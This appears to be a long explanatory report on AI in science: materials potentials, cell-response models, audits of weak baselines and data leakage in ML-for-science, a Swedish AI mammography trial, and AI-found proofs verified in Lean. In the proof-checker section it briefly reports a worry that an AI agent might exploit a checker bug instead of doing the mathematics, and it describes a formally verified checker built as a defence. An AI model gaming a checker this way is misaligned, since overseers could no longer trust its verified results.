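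Deng and colleagues showed in *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) that several learned potentials underestimated the forces on atoms far from their resting positions, because most of the training examples had atoms near rest. A little extra training on displaced atoms corrected much of the error. Learned potentials also inherit DFT's own errors, which more training on DFT data can't remove.

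Machine-learned potentials have advanced materials science more clearly than GNoME's list or MatterGen's oxide have. Researchers can check a potential against DFT on new cases in an afternoon, and they use potentials for simulations that would otherwise be too large or too long. But the gain is in calculation, so when a simulation suggests a better battery material, someone still has to make it, build a battery with it and charge that battery hundreds of times.

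### Predicting how a cell responds

A "virtual cell" would let biologists try a drug or a genetic change on a computer before trying it in a dish. Most current versions only predict how the activity of thousands of genes will change after a perturbation, such as switching off one gene or exposing the cell to a drug.

Experiments alone could never cover all the possibilities. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make roughly 200 million pairs, and the effects of altering them differ between cell types. The usual method of measuring gene activity also destroys the cell, so biologists can't measure the same cell before and after treatment. They compare groups of treated and untreated cells instead, which adds noise.

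Several groups hoped that foundation models would help, because they had trained on the gene activity of millions of ordinary cells and might have learned how genes work together. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared five of these models and two other neural networks with deliberately simple rules (*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, 2025).

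One test used human leukaemia cells in which experimenters had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted gene activity for the other pairs. The simple rule adds the effects of the two separate changes. If some gene's activity is 5.0 in untreated cells (on a logarithmic scale), 6.0 after change A and 5.5 after change B, the rule predicts 5.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 6.5 after both. Every neural network had larger errors than this rule, which requires no training on pairs.

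The most interesting gene pairs are those whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, because the difference shows that the genes interact. The adding rule can never predict these pairs, but the neural networks were no better at finding them than a rule that predicts no change from the untreated cells.

In a second test, the models predicted the effects of perturbing single genes that had not been perturbed in their training data. None of the neural networks consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a prediction that every new perturbation would have the average effect of those in the training data. The poor results are less surprising for three of the five foundation models, which were not designed for this kind of task, but scGPT and scFoundation were designed for it.

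Some researchers replied that the scores were flawed. Most perturbations change only a few genes, so a model that predicts almost no change can have a low average error. Suppose 20 of 1,000 genes change by 1 unit. Predicting no change gives an average squared error of 20 / 1,000 = 0.02. A model that finds all 20 changes but is off by 0.2 on every gene has an average squared error of 0.04. Its error is twice as large, although a biologist would learn far more from it.

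Miller, Mejia and colleagues made this argument in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025). They gave more weight to the genes that respond, and checked that each score separated nearly perfect predictions from uninformative ones. By those scores, some neural networks beat the average-effect baseline. The reply is convincing about the average-effect and no-change rules, which score well partly because their predictions contain little information. It is less convincing about the adding rule, which makes a specific prediction for each pair.

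Others think the models had the wrong data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found some support for this. Their linear model improved only slightly when they gave it information learned from undisturbed cells, but it improved more with information from perturbation experiments in another cell line. Observing many undisturbed cells apparently shows which genes are active together, but not which ones cause the others to change.

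The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its model STATE on more than 100 million perturbed cells. In its developers' tests, STATE was over 30% better than earlier methods at distinguishing the effects of different perturbations on large datasets. STATE was one of several major releases in 2025, along with Evo 2 and Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, which work mainly from DNA sequences. According to Stanford HAI's 2026 survey, the predictions of current systems still need to be confirmed by laboratory experiments.

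The field has at least begun to test its models on data withheld from their makers. In 2025 the Arc Institute launched the Virtual Cell Challenge, a public contest inspired by CASP. The institute measured the effects of silencing 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, gave entrants part of the data and asked them to predict the rest. The contest covers only one type of cell, grown in a dish, but a drug developer would need the predictions to hold in a patient's tissue.

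## How often does AI beat older methods, and are the comparisons fair?

The best-known uses of AI in science became famous because they worked or because someone made striking claims about them, so they are a poor guide to how AI usually performs. To study more typical results, *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) compiles 2,507 head-to-head comparisons of methods from 268 papers in 27 disciplines, published between 2000 and early 2025. Manso, Fu and Thompson work at MIT, but their study is separate from the one about materials scientists that the university disowned.

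### A count of wins and costs

To qualify, a paper had to test at least two methods on the same task and give some indication of how much computing each one needed. Manso and colleagues sorted the methods into AI, traditional statistics and scientific computing. They counted only neural networks as AI. Traditional statistics covers other methods that find patterns in data, including some that most researchers would call machine learning. Random forests, which combine the answers of many decision trees, are one example. Scientific computing covers programs built on equations or known mechanisms, such as physics-based weather models.

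The main results come from the 1,122 comparisons, out of 2,507, in which a neural network replaces an older method. The older method was statistical in 825 of these and scientific computing in 297. Many of the other comparisons don't test whether AI beats older methods. In 661, for example, both methods are neural networks.

The papers use more than 280 different measures of performance, so the team couldn't average them. Instead, it recorded whether the network did better or worse than the older method, and whether it needed more or less computing. A tie in performance counted in the network's favour unless the network needed more computing, in which case it counted against it.

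One network estimated the properties of gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding black holes send out. It ran about 10,000 times faster than the standard method, but its average error was 22% rather than 18%, so the team classified it as faster but less accurate. Another network predicted how much heat spent nuclear fuel gives off. It had larger errors than a statistical method and took about 32 times as long to train.

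Manso and colleagues found very different patterns for the two kinds of older method:

| Result for the neural network | Replacing traditional statistics | Replacing scientific computing |
|---|---|---|
| Better and cheaper | 13.9% | 41.1% |
| Better but dearer | 59.6% | 6.7% |
| Cheaper but worse | 2.8% | 44.8% |
| Worse and dearer | 23.6% | 7.4% |

Neural networks did better than traditional statistical methods in nearly three-quarters of cases, typically using about ten times as much computation. The extra computation can be worthwhile, since many statistical methods need very little to begin with. But in almost a quarter of cases, researchers used more computation and got a worse result, and this share has hardly changed since 2016.

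Compared with older scientific computing methods, neural networks were less accurate slightly more often than they were more accurate, but the median reduction in computation was about 330-fold. Their accuracy has since improved, and the share of comparisons in which they were both more accurate and needed less computation rose from 30.5% in 2016 to 2019 to 49.5% in 2020 to 2024.

In another 79 comparisons, researchers kept an existing program and added a network to speed up or improve part of it. About 70% of these combinations performed better and needed less computing than the program alone. The sample is small, but it suggests that replacing an older method outright is often not the best use of AI.

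### Why Earth science and biology differ

Networks performed better and used less computing power than older methods in 38.3% of comparisons in the Earth and space sciences, but in only 8.0% in the life sciences. Part of this gap comes from differences in the older methods. Biologists mostly compared networks with statistical methods, which already need so little computing power that it is hard to use less. In the Earth and space sciences, about 45% of the comparisons were with scientific computing, which often needs a great deal.

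Manso and colleagues corrected for this by asking what would happen if AI did equally well in every field against each kind of older method. With 55% of comparisons against statistics and 45% against scientific computing, the expected share of better-and-cheaper results is

0.55 × 13.9% + 0.45 × 41.1% ≈ 26%.

The Earth and space sciences did 12 percentage points better than that. The physical modelling sciences, which include physics, chemistry and materials science, had almost the same mix of older methods but reached only 21.7%. The life sciences also fell short after a correction. In comparisons with statistical methods only, networks performed better and used fewer resources in 6.2% of life-science cases, against 13.9% across all fields.

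The low figure for the life sciences mostly reflects cost, though. By the study's counts, neural networks performed better in about 73% of life-science comparisons and 69% of those in the Earth and space sciences. So biologists who switch to a neural network usually get better predictions, but seldom at a lower cost.

There are several reasons to treat all these percentages as rough. The average paper supplied about nine comparisons, so one team's choices can affect many entries. Fewer than half of the 2,507 comparisons included a numerical cost. Of the replacements with a numerical cost, only 10.8% were both worse and more costly, compared with 19.3% of all replacements. The data also end too early to include the newest models.

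The most serious limitation is that Manso and colleagues could count only published results, and they accepted each paper's choice of rival method. If researchers tend to pick weak rivals or leave their failures unpublished, the count will overstate how often AI beats older methods.

### A failed attempt with plasma equations

*I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* describes how McGreivy ran into both problems as a doctoral student in plasma physics at Princeton. A plasma is a gas of charged particles, like the fuel in a fusion reactor. Physicists describe its behaviour with partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes over time to how it varies from place to place. A standard solver computes the solution to these equations on a grid, one time step after another, as a physics-based weather model does.

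In 2019 McGreivy tried a popular alternative, the physics-informed neural network (PINN). It takes a place and a time as input and outputs the value of the quantity there. It can train without solved examples because the training program checks its output against the equation.

An equation that involves only time is enough to show the idea. Suppose a quantity *u* starts at 1 and must obey

d*u*/d*t* = −*u*,

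so that it always falls at a rate equal to its current value. Partway through training, the network's output might be *u* = 1 − *t*. At *t* = 0.5 this output is 0.5, so it should be falling at a rate of 0.5, but it is falling at a rate of 1. The discrepancy is 0.5, and its square is 0.25. The training program averages such squares over many times, adds a penalty if *u* doesn't start at 1, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total. The exact solution, *u* = e^(−*t*), would bring the total to zero.

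The method attracted McGreivy because it is simple and seems very general. The paper that introduced it had shown it working on several well-known equations. McGreivy replaced one of these with a simple version of the Vlasov equation, which describes how the particles in a plasma move. The output looked nothing like the exact solution until McGreivy tuned the settings at length. No amount of tuning helped with a slightly harder equation.

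A friend of McGreivy's at another university had also tried PINNs without success. McGreivy presented the failed experiments only on a poster at an obscure conference, so few people heard of them. The method's inventors had noticed that settings that worked well for one equation could fail for another, but their paper showed no examples of failure. By McGreivy's account, it took four years for anyone to publish a paper about how PINNs fail. That paper now has almost a thousand citations, which suggests many others had run into the same problem.

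PINNs are also slow. For most equations, a PINN takes hours to days to produce an accurate answer, while a standard solver takes between a fraction of a second and a few minutes. Supporters say PINNs are more useful for inverse problems, which work backwards from measurements to unknown causes, but other researchers dispute this.

### Speed at equal accuracy

McGreivy then turned to networks that learn from solved examples and, like standard solvers, work on a grid. Researchers had reported that some of these networks were thousands or even a million times faster than standard solvers, but their way of measuring speed was flawed.

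A standard solver can trade accuracy for speed. Suppose one takes 100 seconds to compute a two-dimensional flow with an error of 0.01%, and a network takes 1 second but has an error of 2%. At these settings the network is 100 times faster, but the solver can use a coarser grid. Doubling the width of each cell leaves a quarter as many cells and usually lets the solver take time steps twice as long, so the calculation takes an eighth of the time. With a common type of solver, the error becomes about four times as large. After three doublings, the solver takes about 0.2 seconds (100/512) and has an error of about 0.64%. It is then about five times faster than the network and still more accurate.

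If a comparison ignores accuracy, a less accurate run of the same solver could appear 512 times faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) therefore required fair comparisons to be made at equal accuracy or equal running time, and against an older method that is efficient for the particular equation. A poorly chosen solver can be hundreds of times slower than a good one.

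Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim searched for every paper that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow and compared its speed or computing requirements with those of a standard method. They left out physics-informed neural networks, which researchers already knew to be slower. Of the 82 papers, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, but 60 of those 76 (79%) used a weak baseline. Two more had doubtful baselines, and the other 14 had strong ones. When one of those 14 papers gave a speedup as its main result, the speedup was only two to five times.

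The most cited paper in the audit introduced the Fourier neural operator, a network that learns to predict flows from solved examples, and reported speedups of up to about 1,000 times. In its comparison, the network took 0.005 seconds and a standard solver took 2.2 seconds, but the solver used a fine grid and was more accurate than the network could be, by a wide margin. McGreivy and Hakim used a different standard solver that matched the network's accuracy on a grid of only 7 by 7 cells. The network was just seven times faster than this solver, and it ran on a graphics chip while the solver ran on a laptop's ordinary processor.

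Another well-known network, from Google, did match the accuracy of the older solver it was compared with, and Google reported that it ran 40 to 80 times faster. But that solver was inefficient. A better one ran more than 80 times faster than the original on the same kind of chip, which made it slightly faster than the network. Google researchers reached the same conclusion in their own tests. One of them, Stephan Hoyer, later called the audit "a nice summary" of why he had moved on to weather and climate, where AI seemed more promising.

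McGreivy and Hakim reran the comparisons in ten papers this way. The stronger baseline beat the network in seven, sometimes by a factor of a thousand.

Even a fair speedup can be worthless if the network runs too few times to repay the cost of training it. The number of runs needed to break even is

*N* = (*C*data + *C*train) / [*t* × (1 − 1/*s*)].

Here *C*data and *C*train are the times spent preparing the examples and training the network, *t* is the time the standard solver takes for one run at the same accuracy, and *s* is the speedup. If preparation and training take 900 hours, the solver takes one hour and the network is ten times faster, each run saves 0.9 hours, so it takes 1,000 runs to make up the 900 hours. An engineer testing thousands of designs may run the network often enough to save time, but a physicist who needs 50 simulations would do better with the solver.

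Two people who build and use standard solvers judged the papers in this audit, and others might have classed some differently. They wrote to every paper's authors, received 15 replies, including six disagreements, and corrected several entries as a result. Their code is public, so anyone can check the ten reruns.

The audit covers papers available by April 2023 and leaves out weather and climate, where the physics-based models are harder to speed up. Johannes Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that sells AI simulations, argues that AI may do better on complex industrial problems than on the simple ones in most papers. That is plausible, because standard solvers are fastest on simple problems, but it needs the same kind of fair test. Rabeh, Herron and colleagues (2025) took a step toward one in *Benchmarking scientific machine-learning approaches for flow prediction around complex geometries*,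 which scored several learned models on the same flows around complicated shapes. *Evaluation of data driven low-rank matrix factorization for accelerated solutions*, a later paper on the Vlasov equation, still calls weak baselines "a particularly pressing issue".

They also affect how to read the MIT count. If a network is more accurate and needs less computing, unequal accuracy can't explain its win, though an inefficient rival could. When a network needs less computing but is less accurate, as in 44.8% of the comparisons with scientific computing, it may offer no advantage, because the older program might have needed just as little computing at the same lower accuracy. Nobody has checked how many of the 297 comparisons have either fault. The 79% in the fluid audit comes from one field, so it can't be assumed to hold in others. But a similar problem has appeared in biology, where simple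 linear models beat elaborate networks at predicting how cells respond to genetic changes.

### The missing failures

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for signs that researchers were holding back poor results. They examined 232 abstracts that reported results, all from papers that cite the Google network. Of these, 220 reported only good results, 12 reported both good and bad results, and none reported only bad ones.

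That could in theory mean that the methods nearly always work, so the pair made a second comparison. They looked at 60 papers that had used physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) to solve fluid equations and had checked the answers against a standard solver. Each team had run both programs, so it must have known that the PINN was slower. Only seven of the 60 papers reported how the two compared in speed or computation, five of them in the abstract. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 61 reported this comparison in the abstract.

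McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence, though not proof, of biased reporting. The evidence is fairly strong, because both groups were solving similar equations and differed mainly in whether the speed made the method look good. Such bias doesn't require dishonesty. Researchers choose which equations to try and which results to emphasise, and a series of small choices in the same direction can make a mediocre method look excellent.

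This kind of publication bias distorts any count of published results, including the MIT one. Manso and colleagues tested for one form of it and found that papers were about as likely to give numerical costs whether AI had done well or badly. But their test can't detect unpublished comparisons.

### Data leakage

A comparison can unfairly favor AI if a weak baseline makes the older method's score too low or data leakage makes the learned model's score too high. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 reviews, covering 17 fields, in which researchers had checked published work in their own fields. Every review had found leakage, which affected 294 papers in total. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

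Some of the faults are basic, such as testing a model on its training data. Others can only be spotted with knowledge of the subject. One model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. In another study, images from the same patients appeared in both the training and the test data, although the model was meant to make predictions for new patients. A study of autism left out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose, so its test was easier than diagnosis in practice.

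The totals don't show how common leakage is in science as a whole, because the list includes only fields where somebody looked for it. The rates vary widely between those fields. A review of machine learning in law found faults in 156 of 171 papers, while one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined civil war prediction in detail. They found 12 papers in which researchers had tested their predictions on held-back data and shared their complete code and data. In four of these, all from leading political science journals, the researchers reported that complex models such as random forests did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four papers and no errors in the other eight.

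In three of the four papers, the leakage came from how the researchers filled gaps in the data. Records for poor or war-torn countries often have missing values, and researchers commonly have a program estimate them from the rest of the table. Suppose a country's income is missing for one year. If the program uses the column that records whether a war broke out, it may learn that incomes are low in war years and fill in a low figure. A model can then "predict" the war from an income that the program partly worked out from the war. Filling gaps in the training and test data together creates a similar problem, because the training data then contain information from the test cases. In the fourth paper, some inputs were close stand-ins for the outcome.

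Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and reran the models. In three papers, the complex models then did no better than logistic regression. In the fourth, their lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC, the same measure as the AUROC used for the antibody designs. *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* (2021), a blog post about an early version of the study, adds that the corrected models also failed to beat a rule that predicts war wherever there was war the year before.

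Random forests count as traditional statistics in the MIT study, so this case isn't evidence about neural networks in particular. Leakage can affect any model that learns from data, including logistic regression. The complex models gained more from it here because they can fit more accidental patterns.

Small test sets also make comparisons uncertain. A fifth paper on civil war reported an AUC of 0.85, but its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. The 95% confidence interval was 0.66 to 0.95, so the model's lead over simpler ones could easily have been luck.

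In a later essay, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why such errors last. Researchers who expect a great deal from AI tend to assume that a poor result is a mistake and keep adjusting the model, but they rarely check a good result for mistakes. A properly tested model can't beat an inflated score that has already been published, and some researchers have told them that this makes sound work impossible to publish. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend contests in which a third party keeps the test data secret, and McGreivy and Hakim name CASP as an example for their own field to follow.

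### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Medicine has an even stronger test, the randomised trial, but many medical models have never been through one. Even a model already in clinical use can do poorly when it is checked independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites one for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that had an AUC of 0.63 in such a check, where guessing would score 0.5.

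AI for reading mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer, has done much better. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to screening with AI support. The AI system, Transpara, rated each examination for risk. One radiologist read the examinations rated low or intermediate risk, and two read those rated high risk (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

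The trial avoided the faults described above. It compared the software with the method that Swedish clinics actually use, and random assignment made the two groups of women comparable. The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between scheduled screenings. These diagnoses came after the software had rated the images, so they could not have influenced its ratings.

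| Result | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from Sánchez and the other figures from Gommers and colleagues. Radiologists also did about 44% fewer readings. In the MIT study's terms, screening with AI was better and needed less work, although the work here was human reading time, not computing.

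The trial tested whether AI support would raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval is below 1.20, so AI support met the trial's criterion. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but should be interpreted with care. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found in that time. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, a problem called overdiagnosis. It is mildly reassuring that sensitivity improved for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they began, which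 are less certain to become dangerous. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

The result also applies to radiologists working with AI, not to AI alone, and it comes from one country's screening programme. In November 2026 England launched a larger £10 million trial that should include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial, called EDITH, had started recruiting by early December, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

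## How did AI advance mathematics without measured data?

In 2026, AI settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, mostly with general-purpose language models, even though the subject has no store of measurements like ERA5 or the Protein Data Bank for a model to learn from. Mathematicians can also test a proof without measuring anything, by checking that each step follows from the earlier ones. By contrast, Swedish researchers needed more than 100,000 women to test one way of using AI to read mammograms.

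### Famous problems settled in 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of 100 points spaced one unit apart has 99 such pairs, and a 10 by 10 grid has 180. Erdős knew of tighter grids in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

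According to the Jacobian conjecture, if a polynomial formula that moves the points of a space scales areas or volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial formula can undo it. For example, the formula that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) slides each horizontal line sideways, which leaves all areas unchanged, and subtracting *y*² from the first coordinate undoes it. By July, a counterexample found with Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude models, had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions.

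Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. To verify it, one can multiply out the scaling factor to confirm that it is constant, then show that two different points land in the same place, which means the map cannot be reversed. A brute-force search is much harder because three polynomials of degree up to 7 in three variables have 360 coefficients between them. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 formulas to try.

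The next result concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20 by 20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using addition and multiplication, which mathematicians write as VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs on 23 November, less than four hours apart.

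The theorist Lance Fortnow's post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives Anthropic's bound, which is that computing the permanent of an *n* by *n* table takes at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, where *c* is a constant. With base-2 logarithms, *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* log *n*), so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. If *c* = 1, for example, it exceeds *n*⁵ once log *n* is greater than 125. The computer scientist Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, because it has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Neither proof settles the better-known problem of P versus NP, because ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply.

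Many other results came out between the summer's results and these announcements. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of papers at once. One of its later results establishes how quickly the number of steps needed to multiply two *n* by *n* tables of numbers must grow with *n*. The school method takes about *n*³ steps. Aaronson (2026) explains in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI found a method in October that takes about *n*^(9/4) steps, and proved in November that no method can have a smaller exponent. For *n* = 10,000, that means roughly a billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors, which can make such methods useless in practice.

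On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the most famous problem of all, the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the hypothesis as the statement that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This limits how irregular the primes can be. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, about 130 more than the true count of 78,498. Mathematicians already knew that, if the hypothesis was true, the formula's error for numbers up to *x* would stay below √*x* × ln *x* / (8π) once *x* passes a few thousand. This bound is about 550 when *x* is a million.

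On 2 December Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this rule fails in some larger number systems. In a system that includes √−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of the four factors breaks down further. Each such system has a finite "class group", which measures how badly the rule fails. Cohen and Lenstra predicted in 1984 what these groups look like on average.

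The new proof concerns the number of members of the group whose fifth power is 1, which is always 1, 5, 25 or a higher power of 5. Across all the systems built on the square root of a negative number, the average is exactly 2, as it would be if three systems in four had one such member and the fourth had five. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that mathematicians proved the version for cubes in 1971. Before the new proof, they had not even shown that the average for fifth powers has an upper limit.

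### How a language model learns to find proofs

A language model first learns to predict text, including much of the mathematics that people have written. This teaches it what proofs look like, but a proof it writes can look convincing and still be wrong. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and is trained to favor the kinds of attempt that succeed.

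In one common version, each attempt's score is its result minus the average result for that problem. Suppose a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the model succeeds in two of eight attempts. The average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the steps in the successful attempts more probable and the steps in the failed ones less so. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing, so the training problems must be ones it solves only some of the time.

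Google DeepMind used this approach to train AlphaProof, a specialised system that helped the company reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Companies train general-purpose models on a wider mix of tasks, such as doing sums with known answers and writing programs that must pass a set of tests. They have published few details of how they trained their 2026 models.

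A trained model can also try the same problem many times. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 500 attempts give a 99% chance that at least one works. This helps only a researcher who can reliably check the results, since about five of the 500 plausible proofs would be correct. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that lacks a necessary idea may fail every time.

For long proofs, developers run several copies of a model as a team of agents. Some agents break the problem into smaller theorems, and others try to prove these or look for mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude spent 11 days, largely on its own, writing a computer-checkable proof of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995. Claude's proof had 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, while Wiles's was 129 pages long.

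### What a proof checker checks

Claude wrote that proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics introduced in 2013. Here is a small theorem in Lean, with a two-line proof:

```
theorem swap (a b c : Nat) (h : a = b) : a + c = c + b := by
  rw [h]
  exact Nat.add_comm b c
```

The top line is the statement that for any natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, if *a* = *b*, then *a* + *c* = *c* + *b*. The assumption that *a* = *b* is named *h*.

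The first line of the proof uses *h* to replace *a* with *b*, which leaves *b* + *c* = *c* + *b* to prove. The second line cites a theorem from Lean's library, that the order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum, and applies it to *b* and *c*. Lean checks that the result matches what remained to be proved and accepts the proof.

If the last line ended in "c b" instead of "b c", it would give *c* + *b* = *b* + *c*. A human reader would hardly notice, but Lean would reject the proof because the two sides are the wrong way round. Yates (2026) remarks in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this kind of check is far stricter than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

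Lean can't check whether a theorem means what its readers think it means. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) describes this as a more serious danger than bugs in the program. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who didn't know this could mistake a valid theorem for a false one, or believe that Lean had confirmed something it had not.

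The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the 17-million-line Riemann proof one day after its release. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

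*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. This rules out the simplest way to cheat, adding the desired conclusion as an axiom. One of the checkers went through the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

A checker could contain a bug that lets a false proof through. AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026), but still built con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false result. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

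*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proof of the same result comes with about 440,000. Google DeepMind's agents also wrote their main theorems on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in Lean, which accepted them.

### Checking in place of measurements

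The Protein Data Bank gave AlphaFold examples to learn from and true structures to score its predictions against. In mathematics, a proof checker can do the scoring. It can check an attempted proof of any statement written in its language, including one that nobody has ever proved. Each proof it accepts can also serve as a new example, so a model with enough computing power can keep adding examples without laboratory work.

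AI still needed data to advance mathematics, even though it didn't need measurements. The models were trained on centuries of human mathematics. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, observed that OpenAI's model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans" to disprove Erdős's conjecture, though he added that no human should get credit for the solution itself. Lean's checks also depend on definitions that volunteers spent years writing.

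A checker can't determine which theorems are worth proving. Infinitely many statements about numbers are true, but nearly all of them are dull. People considered the Riemann hypothesis important long before anyone used a machine to try to prove it.

A checked proof is equally valid whether it was the first attempt or the millionth, so hidden failures don't undermine it as they do comparisons of fluid solvers. They do make it hard to know how often AI succeeds, since companies choose which results to announce. The First Proof challenge, in which Aletheia solved six of ten problems set in advance, is better evidence of the success rate, though the models have improved a great deal since February.

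### How much did people contribute?

Some of the results needed almost no human help. In November Google released six papers by Cogentic, a team of agents that runs on Gemini 4. In *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*, 杨 (2026) reports that the agents started from bare problem statements and that no mathematician took part. One paper improves the proven bound on the time needed to break large numbers into prime factors, which had not changed since 1992. The new method is not useful in practice, because a constant in its running time is 105, compared with about 1.92 for the method people use. Claude worked nearly as independently on Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP. It found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the proof into Lean, and the company's researchers helped with the presentation.

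Others were collaborations between people and AI. One mathematician, Carlo Pagano, worked with Cogentic and a second system of agents on the Cohen–Lenstra result, and the agents generated the arguments, according to *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). Three computer scientists, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to find a faster way to connect all the points of a network at the lowest total cost. They wrote that AI had generated all the main ideas, while they verified, simplified and explained the argument.

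The Riemann hypothesis seems to have needed the most guidance. In August an Anthropic staff member had simply asked Claude to try it. Claude failed but improved a related result, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on Riemann's line, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. Anthropic didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

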